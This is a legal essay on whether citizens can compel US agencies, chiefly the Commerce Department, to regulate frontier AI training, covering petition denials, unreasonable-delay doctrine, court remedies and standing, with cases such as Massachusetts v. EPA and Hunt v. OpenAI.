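The Commerce Department has already declined to enforce one of its own AI regulations. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of closed models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. It also required companies to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign and to check whether the resulting weights could lawfully go to their destination.

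Most of the rule's requirements had a compliance date of 15 May 2025. On 13 May Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. But an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one. BIS sent a new regulation, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, and the White House announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on a chemical plant security blog, reported this and quoted the government's regulatory agenda, according to which BIS meant to rescind portions of the framework and issue something more streamlined. The blogger did not know why BIS had withdrawn the new regulation and expected a revised version before long.

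On 12 May 2026, a year after the press release, the AI Diffusion Rule was still law and Commerce was still not enforcing it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested this legal decision from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Commerce told GAO that the rule stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completes a new rulemaking. In the web version of its press release, Commerce said that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it said that it had "initiated" one.

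GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was final, although the planned rescission was not yet. It also concluded that the policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. Commerce replied that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO disagreed because Commerce had decided that a whole regulation would have no effect on anyone, rather than setting priorities among cases. GAO also pointed to Commerce's claim of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

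A challenge to this policy would very probably fail, even though a published policy of never enforcing a regulation still in effect is, on its face, the best case a claimant could want under the exceptions to *Chaney*. BIS issued the regulation under the Export Control Reform Act, which excludes APA review altogether, so a claimant would never get to argue the exceptions. GAO's decision would not help, because it does not bind a court and the Congressional Review Act, which GAO was interpreting, has its own bar on judicial review. Congress could use that Act to disapprove the policy, but the President could veto the disapproval.

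### Massachusetts v. EPA

*Chaney* expressly did not decide whether courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule. The Supreme Court decided that question in *Massachusetts et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2007). On 20 October 1999, 19 private organisations, including Greenpeace and the Green Party of Rhode Island, had petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. They relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, under which the head of the EPA "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for "any air pollutant" from new vehicles that, in his judgment, contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

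The EPA's general counsel had concluded in 1998 that the agency had the power to regulate carbon dioxide, and his successor told a congressional committee the same two weeks before the petition. Fifteen months after receiving the petition, the EPA asked for public comments and got more than 50,000. It denied the petition on 8 September 2003, under a new President.

The EPA gave two sets of reasons. The first was that it had no authority. It argued that Congress had known about climate change when it amended the Act in 1990 and had chosen research over binding limits. Congress had also dealt with the ozone layer through a special scheme, which suggested to the agency that Congress didn't expect it to tackle global problems under the general one. The EPA also relied on a 2000 decision in which the Supreme Court had stopped the FDA from regulating tobacco under its general power over drugs.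 Finally, it said that the only practical way to cut carbon dioxide from cars was to make them use less fuel, which was the Transportation Department's job.

In its second set of reasons, the EPA argued that regulating would be unwise even if it had the authority. It cited a scientific report commissioned by the White House, which had said that the link between greenhouse gases and warming "cannot be unequivocally established". It also argued that regulating cars would be a piecemeal approach, and that the President preferred voluntary programmes, new technology and more research. Regulation, it added, might make it harder for him to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions.

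The Court rejected all of these arguments by five votes to four, after first holding that Massachusetts had standing. Justice Stevens thought the text left no doubt about the EPA's authority, because the Act defines an air pollutant to include "any" physical or chemical substance that enters the air, and carbon dioxide is one. Later Congresses' failure to pass further legislation did not change the Act's meaning. The tobacco case was different, because treating tobacco as a drug would have meant banning it, and because the FDA had told Congress for decades that it lacked the power. The Transportation Department's work on fuel economy did not excuse the EPA from protecting public health, since two agencies can have overlapping duties.

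His answer to the policy reasons matters more for AI. The Act made regulation depend on the administrator's "judgment", and the EPA had treated that word as permission to weigh whatever it liked. Stevens held that the judgment must be about whether the pollutant contributes to dangerous pollution, which was the question in the statute, and that the word was not a "roving license to ignore the statutory text". If the EPA decided that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, it had to regulate. Otherwise it could decide that they don't, or give a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. Voluntary programmes, foreign negotiations and a dislike of piecemeal measures were irrelevant to the question. Scientific doubt was relevant only if it was so profound that the agency could form no judgment, and the EPA would have to state that openly.

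Justice Scalia's dissent from the Supreme Court ruling pointed to a gap in this reasoning. The Act says what the administrator must do once he has made a judgment, but not when he must make one or which reasons for delay are allowed. Scalia was willing to assume that an administrator with no reasonable basis for waiting must decide at once, but he saw nothing in the text that ruled out waiting for ordinary policy reasons. He has a point about the text. The majority's answer has to be that an agency free to postpone the question for any reason could treat a mandatory duty as optional.

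The victory was also narrower than its fame suggests. The Supreme Court did not order the EPA to regulate anything, or even to decide whether greenhouse gases are dangerous. It left open whether policy concerns could shape what the agency did after such a decision, and it gave the EPA wide latitude over the manner, timing and content of any rule. It held only that the agency must base its reasons on the statute. (The EPA did find a danger in 2009, and has since repealed that finding.)

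Stevens also wrote that courts can review such refusals because they are rarer than decisions not to enforce, they depend more often on law than on fact, and the agency has to explain them publicly. But the review is "extremely limited" and "highly deferential".

### Reasons the Commerce Department might give

The Ohio resident is in a weaker position than the climate petitioners were. Section 202(a)(1) required the EPA to judge whether vehicle emissions contributed to dangerous air pollution and, if so, to regulate them. The Defense Production Act requires no comparable judgment and imposes no duty to regulate, so the department only has to give reasons that fit the Act's purpose and the facts.

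Even so, a petitioner can sometimes win under a statute like that. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), which the Supreme Court cited in *Massachusetts*, a study had found that devices the Agriculture Department allowed on the legs of show horses could injure them. The department explained its refusal to tighten its rules in a couple of sentences that did not address the study. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the refusal back to the department. A carefully reasoned refusal would be harder to challenge, and the Commerce Department has lawyers who can write one.

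The department might first claim that it has no authority. A judge is more likely to reject this reason than any other, because the Act expressly authorises demands for information and, after *Loper Bright*, she need not defer to the department's narrower reading. In September 2024 the department itself proposed regular reports on training runs above 10^26 operations under the same section, though it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Challengers could cite that proposal as evidence that the department once thought it had the authority, as challengers in the climate case did with the general counsel's 1998 opinion. The department could answer that the information must be necessary for administering a defence law, and that a permanent register of the AI industry goes beyond this. That argument is reasonable, but resting a refusal on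 it alone would be risky.

A refusal is much more likely to survive in court if the agency says it has more urgent work, because agencies have limited staff and judges dislike telling them how to use it. This reason has worked even under the Clean Air Act. In 2013 the EPA refused environmental groups' request to start regulating emissions from coal mines, citing its budget and other priorities, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal the following year. The provision in that case let the EPA decide when to act, and the Defense Production Act gives agencies even more discretion, leaving nearly every decision to them.

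The EPA's appeal to scientific uncertainty failed in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) because the agency had to answer a scientific question and hadn't. The Commerce Department doesn't have to answer such a question, so it can treat uncertainty as one consideration among many. But it would be close to irrational for the department to reject a petition for information about training runs because it doesn't know how dangerous they are. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a road-safety agency drop a rule merely by invoking "substantial uncertainty", although courts examine the repeal of a rule more closely than the refusal of a petition. The department would do better to argue that 10^26 operations is only a rough proxy for danger, which is true and which a judge would almost certainly accept.

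A national security justification would probably succeed as well. The comparable argument in *Massachusetts*, about foreign policy, failed because Congress had made the EPA responsible for domestic pollution. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, is meant to serve national defence. Officials could write that a central list of large training runs and their locations would help foreign spies, or that reporting would slow American companies down in competition with China. The resident could dispute both claims, but judges rarely substitute their own view of a security risk for that of officials.

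The last reason the department is likely to give for refusing is that voluntary measures are enough. The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's version of this argument in 2007. Under a permissive statute the reason is lawful, but it still has to be true. The six companies that signed the White House accord did not promise to tell the Commerce Department about a run before it starts, and other developers have promised nothing. A refusal would therefore be open to challenge if the department claimed that the accord already supplies this information, but not if it said it wanted to see how the accord works before writing rules.

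If the department gives several independent reasons for refusing, a court will normally uphold the refusal as long as one is sound and the department would have refused for that reason alone. Because judges are also deferential, a competent official could probably write a two- or three-page refusal that would survive review under present law. Under a law worded like section 202(a)(1), with "training run" in place of "air pollutant", most of the same reasons, including priorities, foreign rivals and the accord, would be irrelevant until the department had either decided whether the runs endangered the public or explained why it couldn't decide.

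In 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission for a rule on deceptive AI-generated campaign advertisements. In September 2024 the commission declined to begin a rulemaking. It instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The petition concerned one use of AI, not training, but any agency might give the same reason for refusing to regulate, that existing law already covers the issue.

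### When the agency does not answer

The department might leave the petition unanswered instead of refusing it. The APA requires agencies to conclude matters presented to them "within a reasonable time", so answering a petition meets the *Norton* test even when issuing the rule does not.

Courts decide whether an agency's delay is reasonable with a six-part test from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let AT&T earn a return of up to 10 per cent on its long-distance business. The return for 1978 was between 9.89 and 10.22 per cent, depending on the method of calculation, and in July 1979 consumer groups asked the commission to work out whether customers were owed a refund. The FCC collected comments until the end of that year and then did nothing for almost five years. When the chairman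 of a House subcommittee enquired, officials promised him a staff recommendation by the autumn of 1981. They missed that deadline and a later one, set for the summer of 1984.

The court collected its earlier decisions into six considerations:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. If Congress has set a timetable, or shown how fast it expects the agency to move, that helps to define what is reasonable.
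3. Delays that are tolerable in economic regulation are less so when human health and welfare are at stake.
4. The court should consider what other work of equal or higher priority the agency would have to put off.
5. It should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It need not find that the agency acted in bad faith.

The D.C. Circuit admitted that this standard was "hardly ironclad" and sometimes vague. The consumer groups did not get an order, because by then the FCC had given the court dates for a decision. The court relied on those dates but retained jurisdiction in the meantime.

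The second consideration is the difficult one for the resident, because the Defense Production Act sets no deadline for answering petitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* notes that without a statutory deadline, courts defer more to an agency's priorities and intervene when the delay becomes egregious. According to another report for Congress, *Agency Delay*, if an agency misses a statutory deadline, some courts routinely order it to act and skip the six considerations, while others still weigh them.

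She would rely on the third and fifth factors, which concern health and harm. The department would reply that a report is paperwork and protects nobody by itself. Judges have been most persuaded when the agency's own experts have already found a danger, so a published warning from the department's AI testing centre would help her more than warnings from any number of academics.

The fourth consideration can defeat a strong case. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed a 180-day legal deadline for deciding on a company's generic drugs. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the delay was unreasonable but refused to order anything, because an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue. A department with only one AI petition pending could not use this argument so easily, but it could point to the export-control work that the same officials have to do.

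### How long claimants have waited

The most striking recent win took eight years. In August 2009 four groups petitioned the EPA to tighten its 2001 standards for lead dust in homes, including by cutting the limit for floors from 40 micrograms per square foot to 10. In October 2009 the EPA granted their request for a rulemaking but set no date. It convened a scientific panel, reviewed the literature and helped organise a housing survey, which was complete in October 2015. The groups heard nothing more from it directly. They went to court in August 2016, and the EPA then estimated that it might have a final rule in 2023.

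In *In re A Community Voice* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled for the groups by two votes to one. The EPA did not dispute that its standards were too weak to protect children. It argued that it had promised only to begin a proceeding, and had done so. The majority said that an agency that grants a petition must finish acting on it within a reasonable time. It reasoned that otherwise an agency could avoid the courts indefinitely by granting a petition and then doing nothing, which would leave it better off than an agency that never replied. The dissenting judge thought that neither the lead-paint laws nor the APA required the EPA to act.

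In *9th Circuit Split Decision Supercharges APA §§ 553(e), 555(b)*, Yeatman disagreed with the majority, pointing out that the EPA had not been idle and citing the panel, the review and the survey. That is fair, but it does not explain why the work had stopped by late 2015 or why the agency wanted another six years. A more serious problem with the decision is that an outgoing administration could grant many petitions in its last week and bind its successor to complete them. The decision also gives a cautious agency a reason to refuse petitions, since a quick refusal is much easier to defend than an unkept promise. If the Commerce Department's lawyers have read it, the department is unlikely to send the resident a letter granting her request.

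An eight-year delay is not unusual among the successful cases. Courts have found delays of four and ten years unreasonable in two cases involving the FCC, and the D.C. Circuit found an eight-year delay unreasonable in *Potomac Electric Power Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1983). The precedents behind the Ninth Circuit's lead decision include two in which the wait was about six years. In one of them, *In re American Rivers* (2004), where the claimants had waited more than six years, the court said that a reasonable time is usually weeks or months. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit also ruled against the EPA for its delay on an eight-year-old petition about chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that the agency's own assessment had linked to dangers to human health.

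The challengers won these cases, but courts usually say they will step in only when a delay is "egregious", a standard repeated in *In re Monroe Communications Corporation*. Judges apply that standard by comparing the delay with the normal pace of agencies, which is already slow. Pierce, in *Agency Delay*, writes that agencies routinely take a decade or more to issue a rule on a serious health or safety issue. He blames Congress for giving them more work, more procedure and less money.

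These delays look absurdly long next to the pace of AI development. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most people have known of large language models for about as long as the shortest of these delays. Eight years ago, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, and its best language model had 117 million parameters. If someone had petitioned an agency then about the most powerful models of the day, the delay would now be long enough to justify a court order. The government can move fast when it wants to. Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic's two models and lifted it less than three weeks later.

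The resident could argue that a "rule of reason" should take account of this, and that a year of agency silence on frontier training does as much damage as five years of silence on telephone rates. None of the six considerations rules out this argument, and the fifth gives her a basis for it. But she would be asking a judge to go well beyond the decided cases to address a harm that has mostly not happened yet.

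### What a court can order

If the resident wins on delay, the court normally orders the agency to answer her petition, but the agency can still deny it. In *American Rivers*, the court gave the agency 45 days to respond and left the content of the response to the agency. A denial would at least give the resident a decision whose reasons she could challenge.

A milder remedy is to make the agency set its own schedule. Officials tend to commit to a date once a judge asks for one, even after ignoring a congressman for three years. In *MCI Telecommunications Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC had delayed for four years, and the court sent the case back for it to prepare a schedule and submit it to the court. A court can also put similar pressure on an agency by keeping the case open, as the D.C. Circuit did in *TRAC*, without ordering the agency to do anything.

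A deadline for issuing an actual rule is a stronger remedy, but it depends on a duty to make the rule. The Ninth Circuit gave the EPA 90 days to propose new lead standards and one more year to make them final, with extensions only if new information required them. The judges conceded that "we lack expertise in fashioning timetables for rulemaking", in a passage quoted by the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. They set a timetable anyway because the EPA had refused even to discuss one with the groups. The Commerce Department has no duty to issue a reporting rule and has granted no petition for one, so the resident could not ask for such a deadline.

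If a court finds that an agency's reasons for refusing to regulate were bad, it sends the matter back for better ones, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The agency may then refuse again on a different ground, and often the second refusal is just better drafted. A remand is most useful to the challenger when the law leaves the agency few acceptable reasons to refuse, as the Clean Air Act did. It mostly gains time and attention when almost any reason will do.

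No court would write the reporting rule itself. Congress gave the power to make such rules to the executive, and a judge who set the threshold at 10^26 operations would be exercising that power in the executive's place. She would also bypass the public's right to comment on a proposal before it binds anyone. A court is poorly placed to write the rule in any case, because it would have only the briefs of two opposing parties to help it decide whether fine-tuning counts towards the total, how to treat a run split between two data centres, and what to do about a developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^25.

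So even petitioners who win completely in court still depend on the agency to act. The EPA issued its first greenhouse-gas standards for cars in 2010, more than ten years after the petition. It issued its new lead-dust rule in 2019, as ordered, but the Ninth Circuit sent that rule back in *A Community Voice v. US EPA* (2021) because it did not comply with the law. The court called the affair a "not very hopeful" saga. The EPA finished a stricter version in October 2024, 15 years after the lead-dust petition.

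## Showing that citizens and organisations may sue

If the Commerce Department refuses or ignores the Ohio resident's petition, she needs standing before a federal court will hear her complaint, and filing the petition does not give her that. In *Gettman v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2002), a campaigner and the publisher of *High Times* magazine challenged the agency's refusal to loosen its controls on marijuana, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case. It held that although anyone interested could petition the agency, only someone harmed by the refusal could ask a court to review it.

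Three Supreme Court decisions largely settle what kind of harm claimants must show to sue. In each, the claimants objected to how the government treated someone else. Anyone who wants the government to regulate an AI company is in the same position.

### Harm that is personal and close

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group sued to make the government apply the Endangered Species Act abroad. The Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding a project that might wipe out a listed species, but in 1986 the Interior Department had decided that this did not apply to projects in foreign countries. To show that it could sue, the group relied on two of its members. Joyce Kelly had been to Egypt and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile, which she believed was threatened by American-backed work on the Aswan dam. Amy Skilbred had been to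 Sri Lanka, where American money was helping to pay for a development scheme in an area where elephants and leopards lived. When the government's lawyers asked Skilbred when she would return, she said that there was a civil war in Sri Lanka and that she would not go back the next year.

The group lost by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia accepted that wanting to see an animal is a real interest, but held that "some day" intentions without a definite plan do not amount to an actual or imminent injury. Justice Kennedy agreed, but conceded that making the two women buy plane tickets might seem trivial.

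In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to give standing to sue. The challengers were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke regularly to people abroad whom American intelligence might well be watching. A 2008 law had made it easier to intercept foreigners' calls and emails, and the challengers expected the government to intercept their side of these conversations too. The decision reversed an appeals court, which had let them sue because it thought their fear reasonable.

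Justice Alito listed what had to happen before the challengers would be harmed. The government would have to target one of their contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get approval from a special court and succeed in intercepting the contact's communications, and one of the challengers would have to be part of the intercepted conversation. Some of them had flown abroad to avoid using the phone, but Alito held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is too uncertain. In a footnote he admitted that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. The following year the Court stated the test both ways, and plaintiffs can now satisfy either version.

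The harm the resident fears from a training run depends on a chain of events about as long. The developer must start the run, the model must acquire a dangerous ability, the safeguards must fail, the model or somebody using it must do serious damage, and the damage must reach her in Ohio. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 per cent (0.5^5).

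*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) involved people who objected to what an agency allowed others to do. After the FDA made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain, doctors who opposed abortion and did not prescribe the drug sued. They argued, among other things, that they might have to treat women who suffered complications. All nine justices ruled against them. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that if the prospect of more patients were enough, doctors could challenge almost any safety rule, and firefighters could sue over relaxed building codes. The doctors also argued that if they could not sue, nobody could. He answered that some questions belong to the political process. Courts will give the same answer to people who argue that a danger to all of humanity must give somebody a right to sue.

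Organisations can sue on behalf of their members if at least one member could have sued alone, the case relates to the organisation's purpose, and the court does not need the members to take part individually. They can also sue over harm to themselves. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a fair-housing group had standing against a company whose agents lied about which flats were available, because the lies directly damaged the group's counselling service. The medical associations in *Hippocratic Medicine* argued that they had standing under *Havens* because they had spent money on studying the drug and informing the public, but Kavanaugh held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Most AI safety groups spend their money on research and advocacy, so they are likely to face the same objection.

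People who want AI to move faster may find it easier to establish standing. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit, filed in September, alleging that the companies coordinated a slowdown at the expense of their paying subscribers. Whether or not the claim has merit, a customer who pays the same price for a worse product has lost money, which courts readily accept as an injury.

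### What difference the missing rule makes

Causation and redressability usually go together in a case about inaction. The claimant argues that the lack of a rule exposes her to harm and that a rule would reduce that harm. Both claims depend on how a company would behave under the rule. Scalia wrote in *Lujan* that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the government regulates, or fails to regulate, someone other than the claimant. Four justices in that case also doubted that an order would have helped the animals, since the American development agency was funding less than a tenth of the Sri Lankan scheme, which might have gone ahead without that money.

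The claimant only has to show that the company's reaction is predictable, not prove what it would do. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of California's rules on car emissions. The government argued that carmakers might go on building electric cars even without the rules. The Supreme Court let the producers sue, reasoning from common sense that petrol sales would probably rise if rules meant to cut petrol use were removed.

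Common sense gives less support to the resident's case for a reporting rule. A developer could comply fully by filing the report and still begin the run on schedule. She would have to argue that officials who knew about a dangerous run would act on it, but that would be a further decision, which no court could order them to make.

A rule requiring developers to pass safety tests before a run begins would reduce her risk much more directly. But under the major questions doctrine, the department probably has no power to make that rule. Asking for a stronger rule would therefore improve her standing but weaken her argument that the department has the authority to issue it.

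### When a statute promises a procedure

*Lujan* makes an exception for procedural rights, which matters a good deal to people who challenge inaction. A procedural right is a statutory right to a step in the government's decision, such as a consultation or an environmental study. In Scalia's example, a person who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue if the government licenses the dam without the study that the law requires. He need not prove that the study would have changed the decision, and he can sue even if the dam will take years to build.

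A plaintiff relying on the exception must still have a personal stake, as the neighbour with the house by the river does. Defenders of Wildlife had pointed to a clause in the Endangered Species Act that allows "any person" to sue over violations, but the Court held that Congress could not turn everyone's interest in lawful government into a personal right of each citizen. The exception relaxes the link a plaintiff must show between the missing step and the decision, but not the link between the decision and the harm. The D.C. Circuit enforced this second requirement in *Florida Audubon Society v. Bentsen* (1996), where environmentalists complained that the Treasury had extended a tax credit to a fuel additive made from ethanol without studying the effects. They argued that the credit would lead farmers to grow more corn, which would increase pollution and damage wildlife areas they visited.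 The court thought it too unlikely that any of this would happen in those particular places.

A lawyer could describe the resident's right to an answer under the APA as a procedural right, but *Gettman* suggests that this would not be enough to give her standing. She would also have to identify a concrete interest of her own that the answer protects, as the neighbour can with the riverside house.

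People who live beside a new data centre could show a concrete harm, such as noise or exhaust from its gas turbines, and could sue if a federal agency approved the site without a required environmental review. But the review would be about physical effects like these. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), which arose from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Supreme Court held that the main federal law on environmental review does not require an agency to study the psychological harm of living with a risk. A judge would be unlikely to read the same law as requiring a study of what a model trained at the data centre might learn to do.

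Congress could create a procedural right that does concern AI. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) propose that laws requiring impact assessments of algorithms should also give the public a right to see the documents and contest them in court. They argue that a regulator who answers only to developers gradually adopts the developers' priorities, and that lawsuits by outsiders would counter this. They model their proposal on environmental impact assessments.

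The proposal would help some people more than others. Metcalf and colleagues use the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in a case involving facial recognition. He could demand changes to the system because it had injured him, not because he belonged to a group that biased data had put at risk. A right to contest an assessment would let someone in that group sue before being injured, if the police were likely to use the system on them. It would do less for a person whose only stake in a model is one she shares with everyone else. *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) confirmed that losing a procedural right does not give a person standing unless the loss affects a concrete interest. Congress cannot remove this limit by statute because the Court derived it from the Constitution.

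### A Hawaii lawyer sues OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a public-policy lawyer in Hawaii, brought a case similar to the resident's, but against a company rather than an agency. In *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay in Scientific American, he wrote that he had spent two years trying to get state legislators to set up an Office of AI Safety, but the bills had died early. In May 2025 he asked the federal court in Honolulu to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company took safety measures it had endorsed, such as devoting 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research. He represented himself and relied on state law, mainly product liability and public nuisance.

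On 17 September 2025, Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hunt had alleged that professional jobs in Hawaii "could" face disruption, that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture and that they "might" affect defence infrastructure. He also alleged "potential" disruption to tourism and the "potential" for AI to worsen inequality. Otake quoted eight sentences of this kind and emphasised the conditional word in each. Under *Clapper*, allegations of possible injury are not enough. Hunt needed to allege facts showing that a particular harm was imminent. Writing "will" instead would not have cured the problem, because a court does not accept a bare conclusion.

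Otake also found that the harms were too vague to be concrete and were not personal to Hunt, who had not shown how they would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii. Read literally, that requirement is too strict. The Supreme Court accepted in *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) that a harm can be concrete even when many people share it, as when one product poisons thousands. A worker who loses her job to a machine is injured whether or not her neighbours lose theirs. But Hunt had written about harms to Hawaii, and had not said that he expected to lose his job or anything else of his own.

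He based his claim to standing on his expertise instead. He had worked on AI policy for years, and he cited decisions of Hawaii's supreme court that he read as giving standing to people with technical knowledge and a long involvement in an issue. Otake replied that federal courts apply a stricter test. She cited a 1988 appeals decision that dismissed a claimant's "computer expertise" as irrelevant, and the Supreme Court's 1972 ruling that the Sierra Club's long concern for wilderness did not entitle it to represent the public. The rule is harsh on people who best understand a technical danger, but it is consistent, because knowing more about a risk does not expose anyone to more of it.

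OpenAI argued that an order against one company in one state would not fix the problem, since its competitors would go on offering comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt answered that OpenAI dominated the market, and that under *Massachusetts v. EPA* it is enough to act against a major contributor. Otake agreed with OpenAI and distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA* because no statute gave Hunt a procedural right. In that case, Congress had authorised the kind of challenge being brought and had given the claimants such a right, which relaxed the tests of immediacy and redressability.

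This part of the ruling is the most open to argument. A court order need not remove an entire injury, and closing the largest source of a danger usually reduces it. But the order Hunt wanted would have been poorly suited to his larger fears even if OpenAI had been the only AI company in the world, because it would have stopped people in Honolulu from using ChatGPT while the company continued to train its next model elsewhere. A ban within Hawaii makes more sense for harms such as misinformation or lost local jobs, and for those harms it is fair to object that competitors would remain.

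Otake let Hunt amend his claims by 8 October, except the one under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which obliges the state government, not companies, to protect natural resources. Hunt filed an amended complaint and asked for an immediate order against OpenAI. On 9 October the court told the company to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). A week later, Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported that OpenAI had repeated its arguments that Hunt was describing potential future harms and that keeping the company out of Hawaii would not cure them. No later ruling seems to have been reported. The September order does not bind other judges, but most of its reasoning is conventional, so a new claimant should expect other courts to reason similarly.

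Otake also quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed a complaint filled with warnings about AI. Chhabria accepted that AI might raise "grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The decision is a weak precedent on standing, because he objected mainly that the complaint ran to nearly 200 pages and buried its legal claims under other material.

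### Counting a risk as an injury

Some courts have accepted a risk of future harm as an injury when the claimant could quantify it. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) challenged an EPA rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that thins the ozone layer. This lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. In March 2006 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because the yearly risk to any one person was trivial. That August it withdrew the opinion and held that NRDC had standing.

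Its second opinion, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), worked with a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 that the rule would give a person non-fatal skin cancer. NRDC had nearly half a million members, and the court inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. (NRDC then lost the case on other grounds.) With 500,000 members the arithmetic is:

expected injuries = 500,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.5

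chance of at least one injury = 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 92%

The percentage assumes that the risks are independent, so that one member's cancer makes another's no more likely. That is roughly true of skin cancer, but not of a disaster that would strike everyone together. An AI catastrophe might, for example, have a 1 per cent chance of happening but injure all 500,000 members if it did.

| | Ozone rule | Single catastrophe |
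|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 0.0005% | 1% |
| Expected injuries among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 5,000 |
| Chance that at least one member is injured | 92% | 1% |

The risk to each member and the expected number of injuries are both 2,000 times higher for the catastrophe than for the ozone rule. Yet there is a 99 per cent chance that the catastrophe will injure nobody, whereas the ozone rule was very likely to injure someone. A judge who considers how much danger each person is in should therefore favour the people worried about AI, while one who considers whether an injury is coming will favour NRDC.

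The court in *NRDC* estimated how many members would fall ill, and its confidence that some would made the injury seem real. Three years later, the Supreme Court cast doubt on that method in *Summers*. The Sierra Club and other groups had challenged Forest Service rules without naming a member whom the rules still threatened. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that among hundreds of thousands of members, some would almost certainly visit an affected forest. The majority refused to rely on such probabilities and required the groups to identify a threatened member, except where the challenged action affects every member. An organisation suing over AI might fit that exception, since a large enough catastrophe would affect all its members. The court would then have to assess the risk to each person.

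The D.C. Circuit had already moved in that direction in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). Public Citizen, a consumer group, believed that a weak standard for tyre-pressure warning lights would lead to more crashes. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that a claimant must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. He worried that nearly everything the government does or doesn't do slightly raises someone's risk of something. The court asked for better evidence, found the group's statistics too weak, and dismissed the case in 2008. Another judge on the panel, David Sentelle, wanted to stop basing standing on probabilities altogether.

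Nobody has set the level at which a risk becomes substantial. If a missing rule on safety tests raised each person's chance of death from 0.9 to 1 per cent, the increase would be 1 in 1,000, or 200 times the risk that satisfied the court in *NRDC*. That comparison gives the resident a serious argument. She can also argue that requiring near-certainty is unfair, because it would let people sue over small harms that happen regularly but not over a disaster that can only happen once.

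Her case is weak on evidence for its numbers. Scientists had measurements from which to estimate how much methyl bromide farmers would release, how much ozone it would destroy, and how skin cancer rises with ultraviolet light. The AI figures in the example above are invented, and the best-known real ones are personal judgements. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* cites a 25 per cent chance of disastrous outcomes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" from an Anthropic employee. The two men described different outcomes, neither figure comes with a date, and nobody can derive from them how much a particular federal rule would help.

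Judges also want plaintiffs to show how likely they themselves are to be harmed. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc v OpenAI Inc* (2024) describes a case about ChatGPT's training data, in which two news publishers feared that the system would reproduce their articles without the copyright details. A federal court in New York denied them standing to seek an injunction because, given the amount of material in the training data, it thought the chance that ChatGPT would plagiarise one of their articles was remote.

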